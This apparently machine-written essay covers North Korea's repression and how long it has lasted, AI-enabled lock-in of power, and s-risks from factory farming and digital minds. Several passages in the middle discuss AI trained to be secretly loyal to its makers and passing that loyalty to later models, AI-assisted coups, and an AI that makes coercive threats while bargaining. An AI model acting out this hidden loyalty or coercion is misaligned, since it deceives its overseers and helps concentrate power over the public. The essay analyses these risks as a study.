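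The North Korean government's most basic method of control is to stop people from organising. Every household belongs to a neighbourhood group of 30 to 50 families watched by an official, and the police make surprise visits to homes. Informers work for several security agencies at once. Two people who trust each other may talk about politics, but they stop when a third joins them. The ruling party runs every club, union and youth league, so North Koreans have almost no way to find out how many others are unhappy.

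The state can also send a disloyal person's parents, children and cousins to a prison camp, which deters people who might be willing to risk their own lives. For *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), the United Nations human rights office interviewed 314 people who had left the country. Interviewees said officials had applied family punishment less strictly in recent years, but satellite images showed at least four political prison camps still operating.

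A hereditary classification called *songbun* ranks people largely by what their ancestors did under Japanese rule and in the Korean War. Families of Kim Il-sung's guerrillas are at the top, and those of landlords and collaborators at the bottom. The government denies that songbun exists, but OHCHR found that it still affects people's lives throughout the country and that only the political elite may live in the capital, Pyongyang. The system gives a privileged minority a strong reason to defend the regime, since any other government would probably end their privileges.

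The regime has survived two successions. Kim Il-sung spent about two decades preparing his son Kim Jong-il, who took over in 1994. Kim Jong-un had been in public life for little more than a year when his father died in 2011. Byman and Lind had judged in 2010 that a coup or revolution was unlikely, but that the regime had not prepared properly for this succession. Kim Jong-un still took power without a coup. From 2013 he purged the government and the army, and had his uncle, one of the most powerful men in the country, executed.

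Foreign governments have helped the regime too. The Soviet Union installed Kim Il-sung, and Chinese troops rescued him in 1950 when American and allied forces had overrun most of the North. China has since been North Korea's main trading partner, and it sends back many who escape. Russia has received North Korean munitions since 2023, and North Korean soldiers have fought for it against Ukraine.

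The Kims have tried not to depend on any of these friends for their survival. According to *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of North Korean newspapers and leaders' writings, the ruling party concluded from the Soviet collapse that it had to strengthen indoctrination and preserve the system at all costs. The collapse also convinced its leaders that a foreign protector might disappear, so they needed their own nuclear weapons, which they first tested in 2006.

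Technology has changed the balance between the state and its people more than once. After the famine, the state's control of information weakened as smugglers brought in video recorders and South Korean films and hungry border guards took bribes. The state has since tightened its control again. By 2022 between 50 and 80 per cent of the population may have owned a mobile phone, but the phones run only approved applications and almost nobody can reach the internet. Laws passed since 2020 allow the death penalty for spreading foreign films or music. People used to bribe their way out of such charges, but OHCHR reports that better surveillance technology and greater determination by the authorities have made this harder. Its evidence comes mostly from escapees, who may have suffered more than average, and few people have escaped since the border closed in 2020.

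### What the regime wants from its people

North Korea's poverty is partly a choice by its rulers. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per person in the North is about one-thirtieth of that in the South, although the two were roughly equal around 1970. Sanctions, floods and a shortage of farmland explain some of the gap. But China and Vietnam became much richer by allowing private business, and their Communist parties stayed in power. The Kims have at most tolerated markets, and they have restricted them again since 2020.

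A ruler who wanted only revenue would probably have reformed. Suppose he takes 40 per cent of an output of 1,200 dollars per person, or 480 dollars. Reform would triple output, but he could then take only 20 per cent, or 720 dollars. He should reform unless he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that he would lose power as a result.

The Kims have reason to think that free people would pose a large threat to their rule (*f*). North Korea borders a rich, democratic half of its own nation. Chinese and Vietnamese reformers had no such neighbor, but East Germany did, and it ceased to exist within a year of opening its border. North Koreans who could travel, trade and read freely would soon learn how people live in Seoul and might question why the Kims should rule. With *f* this large, oppression is the best option for the ruler even if oppressed people produce very little.

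Some of the regime's rules make sense only as ways to control people. Men and unmarried women have to report to state workplaces, many of which have lacked electricity and raw materials. Workers commonly pay their employer to let them earn a living elsewhere, so the employer gains from their payments rather than their labour. During the pandemic, North Korea ordered its border guards to shoot people trying to leave, even though letting hungry people go would have left fewer to feed.

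The regime still extracts a great deal of labour from its people. Prisoners make wigs and false eyelashes for export, and students harvest crops without pay. The state mobilises "shock brigades" for mining and construction, and in recent years it has put thousands of orphans and street children to work in coal mines and other dangerous places. According to the news report *UN says rights deteriorated in N.Korea in last decade*, UN officials think some of this forced labour could amount to slavery. Human rights advocates cited in KEI's *North Korea's Human Rights Record Worsens as UN Pushes for Concrete Benchmarks* say that the nuclear and missile programmes also depend on forced labour.

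Security therefore seems to be the main purpose, and much of the labour serves it. If machines took over the mining and construction, the Kims would still be just as afraid of a free population. The new limits on markets are harder to interpret, because driving out private grain sellers made the state the country's main grain retailer, which gave it revenue as well as control.

The regime spends little on supporting its population. It stopped feeding most people in the 1990s and now gives rations only to groups such as soldiers and senior officials. Over 40 per cent of the population is undernourished. By its own figures, the government spends nearly 16 per cent of its budget on the military, and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; North Korea* (2026) describes hunger worsening in 2025 while the government prioritised weapons. Rulers spend almost nothing on people who grow or trade their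 own food, so even a poor regime can go on oppressing people who produce little for it.

### How long such regimes have lasted

North Korea has already outlasted the other well-known totalitarian states.

| Regime | Years in power | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia (1975–1979) | 4 | Vietnamese invasion |
| Nazi Germany (1933–1945) | 12 | Defeat in war |
| Fascist Italy (1922–1943) | 21 | Defeats in war, after which the king dismissed Mussolini |
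| Soviet Union (1917–1991) | 74 | Reform, then break-up |
| North Korea (since 1948) | 78 so far | |

The Soviet figure is generous, because repression eased greatly after Stalin died in 1953. *Why North Korea Survives* (Greitens, 2024) counts North Korea among the few regimes that survived both the collapse of communism and the waves of democratisation that followed.

Most dictatorships are much shorter than the Kims'. The political scientist Barbara Geddes calculated in 1999 that military governments since the Second World War had lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. If single-party regimes lasted 23 years on average and faced the same risk of falling every year, each would have about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 78 years. Among 30 such regimes, one would probably get that far by luck. The Kims' methods have surely helped,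 but anyone who studies a dictatorship because it lasted longest will tend to give its methods too much credit.

Older kinds of oppression have lasted longer. The Joseon dynasty ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910, and for most of that time it kept a large class of hereditary slaves, perhaps a third of the population at its height. Their condition counts as a long-term dystopia if the standard is many centuries with little chance of escape. The state and the nobility wanted the slaves for their labour, which fits the four-premise argument. But the Joseon kings had no free and prosperous Korea next door. They also did not try to supervise every conversation, and a regime that tries to control everything has many more ways to fail.

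### War, revolt and succession

*Stable totalitarianism* is a regime of total control that lasts for many centuries or forever. The researcher Stephen Clare wrote *Risks of stable totalitarianism* for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The article attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to war, resistance at home and failed succession, and considers how advanced AI could protect a ruler from each.

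Foreign armies overthrew the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes. A state with a long lead in AI might be able to remove this threat by conquering its rivals or frightening them into obedience, then watching for anyone developing technology that could challenge it.

A country might also outgrow its rivals. If it started with a quarter of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would have 99 per cent of the total after about 25 years. This relies on the strong assumption that the others could neither copy its technology nor stop it during that time.

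North Korea has already made invasion very unlikely without dominating other countries, because its nuclear weapons would make the war too destructive. But AI could undo that protection if a rival's systems could find and disable the missiles before launch. A technological lead protects whoever has it, so dictators who fall behind are in danger.

Large revolts often succeed when soldiers and police stop defending the regime, as happened in Iran in 1979 and in much of eastern Europe in 1989. Kulveit and colleagues noted that a ruler with automated forces would not face the danger of such defections. Hadshar (2025) adds in *Extreme power concentration* that both strikes and uprisings would then be ineffective.

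AI would also make surveillance far cheaper. East Germany's secret police used about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers to watch 16 million citizens, and still missed a great deal. If each of North Korea's roughly 26 million people speaks 16,000 words a day, together they speak about 416 billion words a day. In 2025 small commercial language models could process text for around 10 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, processing a transcript of everything said in the country would cost about 20 million dollars a year, less than a dollar a person. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, and a cheap model would make many mistakes, but the cost of paying people to listen would no longer limit surveillance.

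Corruption is a weakness of North Korea's present system that machines might remove. Almost all the former senior officials OHCHR interviewed said they could not avoid taking bribes, because the state paid them so little and expected them to raise money. Bribery hurts people who cannot pay, but it lets others travel, trade and escape punishment. OHCHR warned that reducing corruption without lifting the restrictions would make it even harder for people to live.

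A dictator's successor may have different goals. Stalin's successors released most of his political prisoners, Mao's dismantled his communes, and Spain became a democracy within three years of Franco's death. Dictators have tried to delay succession by living longer. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-sung paid for research into longevity and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. The Kims have kept control by passing power from father to son, which works only as long as each heir is willing and able to maintain the system. An AI successor could maintain it more reliably.

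### Preserving a ruler's goals

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The institution would need AI that reliably did what its founders intended, and enough power to defend itself.

Human institutions change partly because each generation has to learn its aims from the one before. A digital system can store its aims exactly. It can also keep several copies, compare them regularly and overwrite any copy that differs from the majority, which engineers call *error correction*.

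Suppose each copy of an instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the system checks the copies once a year. With one copy, corruption is almost certain within 10,000 years. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 3 in a million each year, or about 3 per cent over 10,000 years. Five copies reduce the 10,000-year risk to about 1 in 10,000, and more copies would reduce it further.

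The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If all of them run the same flawed software, or one attacker can reach them all, the vote gives no protection. Spreading them over different places and kinds of hardware would help.

Storing an instruction exactly also does not settle what it means. An order to keep the Kim family in power does not specify which of 10,000 descendants should rule in 2900, or whether a digital copy of one would count. Finnveden and his co-authors thought that a system could store minds as well as rules, and consult them about new situations. Restarting each mind from the original before every consultation would keep its opinions from gradually changing. This is a reasonable answer in principle, though nobody has built a system that anyone would trust with such a task for even a decade.

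An unchanging system could also preserve aims that no longer serve any purpose. A dictator who feared his subjects might order it to keep them under guard, and it could go on doing so long after he was dead and nobody could threaten the system.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Permanent rule could begin in a democracy as well as in a dictatorship. Coups almost never happen in established democracies, partly because so many people would have to cooperate. Hadshar described several ways AI could let a small group seize power without that cooperation. A government might build military AI that obeys the head of state personally, with no obligation to refuse illegal orders. A company might train its AI systems to be secretly loyal to its executives, and those systems might then help build later generations with the same hidden loyalty. A state or company with the best hackers could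 take over or disable other people's military systems.

A coup could succeed with a small force. In past coups, a few battalions have sometimes taken a capital because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. *Here Are The Pathways* lists secret loyalty, open loyalty, better surveillance and AI successfully aligned with bad values as routes from an AI-enabled coup to totalitarian rule. It also says that researchers have done little empirical work on the problem. These routes are plausible, but nobody knows how likely any of them is.

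Hadshar also considered a slower process without a coup. In a fictional scenario, the American government puts all advanced AI development under a secret council to stay ahead of China, and one company supplies the council's computers and advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would strengthen the company, the council's economic models predict disaster, and he gives up. By 2035 the company's executives can get almost any decision they want, although elections continue.

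Hadshar acknowledged that seizing one government is much less than controlling the world. The leader would face other nuclear powers, other AI developers, and many allies who had expected a share of the power. But a person who controlled one large country could use its resources to extend their control, and might do lasting harm even without extending it.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

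A dictator who gives an AI system control of his army has to trust the system. If it pursues goals he did not intend, he may be its first victim, and Hadshar expects this worry to discourage some people from trying. He also has to trust the engineers who built it, as earlier dictators had to trust their guards, because a secret loyalty that can put a person in power could also be used to remove him.

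AI might also weaken dictators. *Totalitarianism*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, mentions that AI could destabilise such regimes or help to prevent them. 80,000 Hours notes that new technology could help opponents share information. In North Korea, however, mobile phones spread during a decade in which the government tightened control. A state that controls every network from the start, though, has an advantage that a new dictator in an open society would lack.

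The political objection is that most people, including most powerful people, would lose if somebody else took permanent control. Presidents, generals, billionaires and rival companies have reason to prevent it, and in a democracy so do voters and the press. *AGI and Lock-in* made its strongest claims about a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution. A would-be tyrant could instead expect those powers to work together to stop him.

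This objection is strong while people can see what is happening and can still act. It is weaker if progress is so fast that the leader's rivals find out too late. Opponents may also make things worse by each trying to seize power first.

### The arithmetic of persistence

The length of a dystopia depends on every way it can end. Suppose a totalitarian government rules the whole world. In each century there is a chance *r* that people recover their freedom and a chance *e* that humanity dies out. Otherwise the regime enters the next century facing the same risks. Its mean duration *D*, in centuries, is one century plus the chance that it continues multiplied by the same mean duration again:

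*D* = 1 + (1 − *r* − *e*) × *D*, so *D* = 1/(*r* + *e*).

The share of such regimes that end in extinction is *e*/(*r* + *e*).

If such regimes have a 50 per cent chance per century of ending in recovery and a 1 per cent chance of ending in extinction, they would last about 196 years on average (1/0.51 centuries). About 2 per cent of them would end in extinction.

For a regime to last 10,000 years on average, its chances per century of recovery (*r*) and extinction (*e*) have to add up to 1 per cent. If the chance of extinction alone is 1 per cent, recovery has to be impossible, and every such regime ends in extinction. If the regime cuts the extinction risk to 0.2 per cent, the chance of recovery can be 0.8 per cent, and a fifth of such regimes end in extinction. A very long-lived dystopian regime therefore has to be unusually good at preventing wars, plagues and accidents as well as revolts,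 and anything that makes extinction likely also makes lasting dystopia less likely.

| Recovery per century (*r*) | Extinction per century (*e*) | Mean duration | Share ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 196 years | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 909 years | 9% |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 10,000 years | 20% |
| 0% | 1% | 10,000 years | 100% |

North Korea's survival for 78 years is only weak evidence that its regime is nearly permanent. A regime with a 50 per cent chance of ending each century would have about a 58 per cent chance of lasting that long, compared with about 99 per cent for a regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each century. North Korea's survival therefore raises the odds that it is the second kind of regime rather than the first by a factor of only about 1.7. People who already thought permanence very unlikely should still think so.

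Averages can also mislead if regimes differ. Suppose 99 out of 100 regimes would last 196 years on average, while the other has reduced its combined risk to 1 in 10,000 per century. That one would last a million years on average and raise the mean for all 100 to about 10,200 years. Almost all the expected years of oppression would then come from a single regime unlike any in history. History provides little evidence of how common such regimes would be, because nobody has yet had the technology to create one.

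### Clare's estimate

Clare's article for 80,000 Hours gives a rough estimate for about the next century. It puts a 25 per cent chance on technology making permanent rule possible, 25 per cent on somebody then trying to achieve it, and 5 per cent on that attempt succeeding. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.3 per cent. (The economist Bryan Caplan's estimate for a totalitarian world government is higher.)

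This figure is low partly because the technology may never arrive. If it does, the risk is 25 per cent times 5 per cent, or 1.25 per cent (1 in 80). An earlier version of the article put the overall risk at about 1 in 30,000, roughly ninety times lower than the present figure. The article acknowledges that its estimates are uncertain, and the size of the revision suggests that one should not put much weight on any particular number.

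The 25 per cent chance that somebody tries looks low. About half the world's countries are autocracies, and few of their leaders give up power willingly. If 20 leaders had access to the technology and each had a 5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be 64 per cent. That would raise the total to 0.8 per cent if the chance of success stayed the same. Success might be less likely, however, since some of those leaders would have few resources and strong enemies.

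In the 5 per cent estimate, success requires a decisive advantage over rivals. Clare's article also considers a tyrant who entrenches himself in one large country without defeating any others, and suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to affect the distant future. North Korea shows that a regime can be secure at home and well defended even if it is much weaker than its enemies. The estimate probably gives too little weight to this possibility.

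### Part of the future, and cruelty without a purpose

David Althaus, who researches the long-term danger from malevolent leaders and fanatical ideologies, made a similar objection in his reply to Clare. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future. He thought it considerably more likely, perhaps above 1 per cent, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a substantial part of it and cause suffering on an astronomical scale. He stressed that he had not thought deeply about the number.

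Althaus also doubted that other countries would unite against such a regime. Autocracies sometimes cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do now. He guessed that autocracies control 20 to 25 per cent of the world economy, and a simple projection would give them a similar share of the future. Whether they kept it would depend on how easy territory was to defend and how much their neighbours would risk to help strangers.

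The projection assumes that these governments do not reform, which many autocracies eventually have. Dictators also make unreliable allies. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after signing a pact with Stalin, and Communist Vietnam overthrew the Communist Khmer Rouge. But tyranny could persist without an alliance. Free countries have lived beside North Korea for 78 years because an attempt to liberate it could kill millions. If people spread into space and distant settlements were easy to defend, free countries might leave a tyranny in place indefinitely for the same reason. Even if tyrannies ruled only a small fraction of a very large future population, their victims could outnumber all the people who have lived so far.

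Technology that made a tyranny permanent could also remove the ruler's main reason for being cruel. Fear seems to explain most of what the Kims do, and Hadshar observed that leaders who were certain of keeping power would no longer have a rational reason to censor speech or torture opponents. Free people would pose no threat to a completely secure ruler. If their work were also worth nothing, supporting them would take fewer resources than oppressing them.

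This hopeful argument has two problems. First, a ruler might be secure only because machines watched everyone, in which case he could not stop the surveillance without becoming afraid again. His subjects could be comfortable but never free, much like the people in Kaczynski's shepherded society. Second, some rulers would want to hurt people even when they had nothing to gain or fear.

Althaus worried most about this possibility. He distinguished *malevolence* (traits such as sadism and psychopathy) from *ideological fanaticism*, an absolute belief in a doctrine that forbids doubt and treats opponents as evil. A sadist enjoys other people's pain, while a fanatic may think that sinners or traitors deserve it and that stopping the punishment would be wrong. Neither motive is economic, so both would persist after machines made labour worthless.

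Retribution of this kind has some popular support. In a pilot survey by Althaus, 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. A pilot is weak evidence about people in general, and agreeing with a statement is very different from acting on it. Still, several major religions have taught for centuries that eternal punishment is just, and some of their most respected theologians wrote that the saved would enjoy seeing it.

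Althaus thought some fanatics with advanced AI might decide that giving up their faith was the greatest possible evil, and use the AI to make the world fit their beliefs rather than to find out whether those beliefs were true. A ruler who locked in his goals would be particularly likely to do this, because the purpose of lock-in is to prevent anyone from changing their mind.

Fanatics and sadists would also be harder to bargain with than selfish rulers. If a selfish ruler's factories caused suffering as a side effect, people who cared about the victims could pay him to use a slightly less efficient method that avoided it. A ruler who valued the suffering itself would want far more in return, and might refuse any offer.

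## Factory farms and digital workers

Chicken farmers want to sell cheap meat, and the cheapest way to produce it gives the birds miserable lives. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, called such suffering *incidental* because the people who cause it do not intend it. They are indifferent to it, or would like to avoid it but will not pay the extra cost. Unlike the cruelty of sadists and fanatics, incidental suffering should fall when a painless method becomes cheaper, because producers will switch to it. Farm animals are the largest existing test of that prediction, and the machines that replaced human workers would be a harder one if they could suffer too.

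### The growth of animal farming

People have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* counts 83 billion in 2022, and Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) counts 87.9 billion in 2024. That is an increase from roughly 3 animals per person each year to nearly 11.

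Most of the increase came from chickens. The table uses figures that the Irish Farmers Journal took from a United Nations report.

| Meat | 1961 (million tonnes) | 2022 (million tonnes) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 7.5 | 128.3 | 17-fold |
| Pork | 24.7 | 123 | 5-fold |
| Beef | 27.6 | 66.1 | 2.4-fold |
| Sheep meat | about 5 | 11.1 | 2.2-fold |

A cow yields around 200 kilograms of meat and a chicken less than 2, so a family that switches from beef to the same weight of chicken causes the deaths of more than 100 times as many animals. Concern about climate and heart disease has encouraged this switch.

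Faunalytics calculated that the number was still rising in 2024, by 1.85 per cent, about twice as fast as the human population. At that rate it would double in 38 years. *Global demand for meat and dairy set to rise* (Mishra, 2025) describes an official forecast that the output of meat, dairy and eggs will grow by 17 per cent by 2034 and the number of livestock by 7 per cent. Farmers would therefore get about 9 per cent more from each animal.

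Not all these animals live on factory farms, a term with no agreed definition. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) uses American rules, which classify farms by how many animals they hold and whether they confine them for more than 45 days a year, but not by how much space each animal has. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimated that about 99 per cent of American livestock live on factory farms by this measure. It put the worldwide share for land animals at 74 per cent, or about 23 billion animals at any moment, but warned that this figure depends on an older source with unclear methods. It also estimated that fish farms hold between 39 billion and 216 billion fish, nearly all in intensive conditions.

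### How confinement became cheap

Before the 1920s, farmers could not keep chickens indoors all year, because birds without sunlight ran short of vitamin D and developed rickets. Once chemists identified the vitamin, farmers could add it to the feed. From about 1950 they also added antibiotics, which made the birds grow faster and limited the infections that spread in crowded sheds. With automatic feeders and fans, one worker could then look after tens of thousands of birds.

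Breeders changed the animals as well. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 chicken breed alongside a 2005 breed on the same feed. After eight weeks, the older breed averaged 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Many fast-growing birds have trouble walking because their legs and hearts do not keep up with the weight of their muscles.

All this greatly reduced the cost of meat. According to American industry figures, a chicken in 1925 took 16 weeks to reach 1.1 kilograms and ate 4.7 kilograms of feed for each kilogram it gained. A modern bird reaches 2.9 kilograms in under seven weeks and eats about 1.8 kilograms of feed per kilogram gained. If feed costs 30 cents a kilogram, the feed cost of a kilogram of live chicken has fallen from 1.41 dollars to 54 cents. Lower prices attracted more customers, so farms raised many more chickens, much as the cotton gin had increased the demand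 for slaves.

Some of these inventions, such as vitamins and antibiotics, could have made the animals' lives better by preventing or curing disease. But a farmer who crowded his birds in 1920 lost many of them, so he had some financial reason to keep them healthy. The new methods weakened that incentive. The share of chickens that died before slaughter fell from 18 per cent in 1925 to about 5 per cent, while their living conditions became worse in most other ways. Pigs and cattle have had similar experiences. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* reports that farmers commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic, and typically take calves from their mothers soon after birth.

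In the ruler's comparison, farm animals are about the easiest population to oppress. Their output is valuable, they cost little to keep, and a fence or shed is enough to contain them. Fear of rebellion led the sultan of Oman to build clinics, but farm animals will never revolt, so they have no similar protection. A hen's treatment can improve only if people act on her behalf or someone finds a cheaper way to make eggs.

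Intensive farming of this kind is less than a century old, so it has not lasted long enough to count as a long-term dystopia. It might also fail to qualify because the definition requires most beings that can suffer to live under others' power, and wild animals far outnumber farmed ones. Baumann noted that it is several orders of magnitude too small to be an s-risk.

### Substitutes for meat

Tractors replaced working horses because they pulled more for less money. A cheap enough substitute for meat could likewise replace farmed chickens. Such a substitute may be possible because a chicken uses much of its feed to keep warm, move about and grow bones and feathers that nobody eats. *Cultivated meat*, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks, could avoid some of that waste.

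Unlike a tank, however, a chicken digests cheap maize and soya, regulates its own temperature and fights off infections. Cells in a tank need purified nutrients, and because they have no immune system, a few bacteria can ruin a whole batch. David Humbird, a chemical engineer, estimated in 2021 that even very large plants would struggle to produce cells for less than about 37 dollars a kilogram. Ordinary chicken costs a few dollars a kilogram when it leaves the slaughterhouse.

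The cost of cultivated meat has fallen a long way since the first samples. In 2016 Bruce Friedrich, a longtime promoter of alternatives to meat, shared a single chicken nugget with a friend. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026), he guessed that it had cost about $15,000. By March 2025 a five-course dinner in Washington could serve cultivated meatballs and salmon to more than 60 people. In November 2025 the company Mission Barns sold packs of eight meatballs for $13.99, or about $1.75 each, in one Californian shop on one day. That was several times the usual supermarket price, and Opeyemi notes in *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* that the meatballs were mostly plant protein with some cultivated pork fat.

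A year later the news was mixed. Fox's *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production* (2026) reports that Upside Foods began selling its chicken more widely in California after expanding its factory and cutting its costs. Yet The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) describes an industry held back by high costs, slow regulators and sceptical customers. Private investment has fallen by 95 per cent, and two prominent companies, Meatable and Believer Meats, have closed. According to FoodIngredientsFirst's *A very good time to invest* (2026), the head of the French firm Parima told a conference that it now produces duck cells by the ton at a price that "makes sense". But he was promoting his company, and the world's farms produce a tonne of poultry meat every quarter of a second.

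The law differs a great deal from place to place.

| Place | Status of cultivated meat in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Legal since 2020 for approved products; regulators cleared Parima's duck cells in April 2026 |
| United States | Legal for products that pass federal review, except where states forbid it |
| Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska | Bans on sale |
| Indiana, Texas, South Dakota | Temporary bans, ending in June 2027, September 2027 and June 2031 |
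| European Union | No approval yet; the first safety opinion could come in early 2027 |
| Italy, Hungary | National bans |
| United Kingdom | On sale in pet food |

Supporters of these bans have often said openly that they want to protect farmers. No comparable movement had the power to outlaw tractors to protect horse breeders. People who profit from an outdated method can keep it in use for a while, and in farming they are numerous and well organised.

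Other substitutes are cheaper but have not replaced many animals. Plant-based meat makes up only around 1 per cent of US retail spending on meat, and its sales have fallen since the early 2020s. Plant milks have done much better, with about a seventh of retail milk sales. Companies can also make milk proteins using microbes or altered crops. Protein Report's *Upside Foods launches cell-cultured chicken in California restaurants* (2026) notes that California has approved one company's process for animal-free mozzarella, and that federal officials have tentatively found that a soybean engineered to make milk protein poses no unusual risk as a plant pest.

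Cheap substitutes for most meat may well arrive this century, since artificial intelligence could speed up the biological research and no law of nature rules them out. But they would have to replace nearly all meat to end the mass killing of animals. If they replaced nine-tenths of today's meat from every species, people would still kill almost 9 billion land animals a year, only slightly fewer than in 1970. Some customers would pay more for meat from an animal because they thought it natural or traditional, so chickens might survive in much larger numbers than horses, which people kept because they enjoyed their company.

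### Hanson's copied minds

As far as anyone knows, the machines that now replace animals and human workers feel nothing. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a future in which the machines are people. Engineers in this future learn to scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Hanson called such a copy an *em*, short for emulation. It would have the original person's memories, skills and personality. It could do the same office work, and it could control a robot body to do physical work.

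An em's owner could copy it as easily as any other program, and Hanson argued that competition would then drive wages down to the cost of running a copy. Suppose an accountant earns 50,000 dollars a year, and the computer, electricity and cooling for an em of her cost 1,000. Anyone who hires out a copy at the going rate makes a profit of 49,000 dollars. Others then make more copies, which pushes the wage down until an em earns only about 1,000 dollars.

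The fall in wages could take an enormous number of copies. In the formula for output that Barnett used, with labour's exponent at 0.6 and capital and technology fixed, wages drop 50-fold once the workforce has grown about 18,000-fold, or about 14 doublings. A human population that doubled every 30 years would need over four centuries to grow that much, and in practice it would run short of food first. Ems that doubled every month would need 14 months. But they could multiply only as fast as factories made computers, and wages would fall more slowly if capital grew too.

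Employers would not have to force ems to accept these terms, because if 999 people in every 1,000 refused to let copies of themselves work for so little, employers would copy the one who agreed. Hanson expected most ems to descend from perhaps a few hundred unusually productive people who did not mind working nearly all the time. Many would be copies split off to do a task for a few hours and then ended or retired to a much slower speed.

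Ordinary humans could not compete for work in such an economy and would have to live on whatever property they owned. They would become economically redundant at the same time as a vast new population of workers appeared, whose labour was worth exactly what it cost to keep them.

Hanson did not regard this as a dystopia. Low wages hurt people mainly through hunger, cold and illness, and an em need not experience any of these. Pleasant virtual surroundings would cost little compared with the computing power needed to run its mind. He also expected ems to take pride in their work, as many busy people do now. To those who find the picture horrible, he replied, roughly, that most people in history have lived near subsistence and still wanted to live.

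This is a fair point about poverty, but the workers' happiness would still depend on what makes them productive. Employers will make contented ems if those do better work, but if anxious ems do slightly better work, employers who choose contented ones will lose business to competitors who don't.

### Bostrom's competitive economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the same problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) and extended it to artificial minds that are not copies of anyone. He considered both digital workers who earn wages and those who are owned. Their standards of living might not differ much, because copying would quickly make free workers almost as cheap as slaves. Domar expected owners to lose interest in slavery under that condition.

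Digital workers would have even worse alternatives than a serf or a migrant without a passport. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the chance to earn a living elsewhere protects a worker from coercion. A digital mind cannot go anywhere unless somebody gives it a computer to run on. Its owner can pause, alter or delete it without needing guards.

Bostrom also described how an employer could get more work from a mind that can be saved and reloaded. The employer could record the state of a worker who has just returned from a restful holiday, start a copy from that state each morning, and delete the copy in the evening. Running the recording a million times would yield a million days of rested work from one week's holiday, and no copy would ever have another holiday. Whether this wrongs the copies depends partly on whether deleting one is more like death or like losing the memory of a day, and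 philosophers disagree about that.

Bostrom asked whether the most efficient work would be enjoyable. Humans evolved to like play, music and friendship partly because these once helped them to survive, but a competitive economy might favour minds with none of these tastes, or even minds with no experiences at all. Firms could break a mind into modules for language, planning and calculation, and buy each one from the cheapest supplier. Bostrom compared the resulting world, full of wonders that nobody experiences, to "a Disneyland without children". People who worry mainly about suffering would find that outcome much less alarming than a world full of miserable workers.

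Digital workers complicate the second premise of the redundancy argument. Automation makes human labour worthless to a ruler only by supplying another kind of labour. If the new workers can suffer, automation moves exploitation to them instead of ending it. In the ruler's comparison, a digital worker might produce 10 and cost 0.1 to run and nothing to guard, so oppressing it yields 9.9. If a version that never suffered cost the same to run but produced only 9, it would yield 8.9. An owner would then choose it only if he valued preventing the suffering at 1 or more.

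Selfish owners could also be AI systems. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) considers an AI system with no concern for suffering that builds factories, "worker bots" and supercomputers to pursue some other goal. It would create minds that suffer if doing so were even slightly more efficient.

### Three types of s-risk

The prospect of so many digital workers is one of the main reasons researchers take s-risks seriously. Baumann sorted s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Besides *incidental* s-risks, there are *agential* ones, in which somebody causes suffering on purpose, and *natural* ones, in which nobody is involved in causing it.

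| Type | Examples | Would a cheaper method that involves no suffering help? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental, from production | Factory farming, slavery, digital workers who suffer | Yes |
| Incidental, from research or entertainment | Animal testing, detailed simulations of people | Only if it serves the purpose equally well |
| Agential | Sadism, retribution, threats during a war | No |
| Natural | Wild animals on many planets | No, because nobody is producing anything |

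According to the redundancy argument, rulers stop exploiting people or animals when something cheaper does the job. The argument therefore addresses only incidental suffering, and mainly the part that comes from production. It is harder to apply to research. DiGiovanni imagined a civilisation that simulates the evolution of other intelligent species to predict how they would behave. A simple model might not be accurate enough, and an accurate one might contain creatures that suffer as real ones do, in which case their suffering would be part of what made the simulation useful.

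Some agential risks involve no cruelty in the ordinary sense. An AI system bargaining with another that has different goals might threaten to create suffering that neither wants, and might carry out the threat if bargaining fails. A mistake could also make a system pursue the opposite of a good goal. DiGiovanni gives a small example from OpenAI, where researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce such text instead. A system whose makers had nearly succeeded in training it to care about suffering would be more exposed to this error than one whose goals had nothing to do with suffering.

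Baumann thought natural s-risks were less worrying than the other kinds because there is no sign that life is common in the universe. If people spread wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental. Settlers might do this with good intentions, because they value untouched nature. A thousand planets with an ecology like Earth's would contain roughly a thousand times as much hunger, disease and predation as Earth does.

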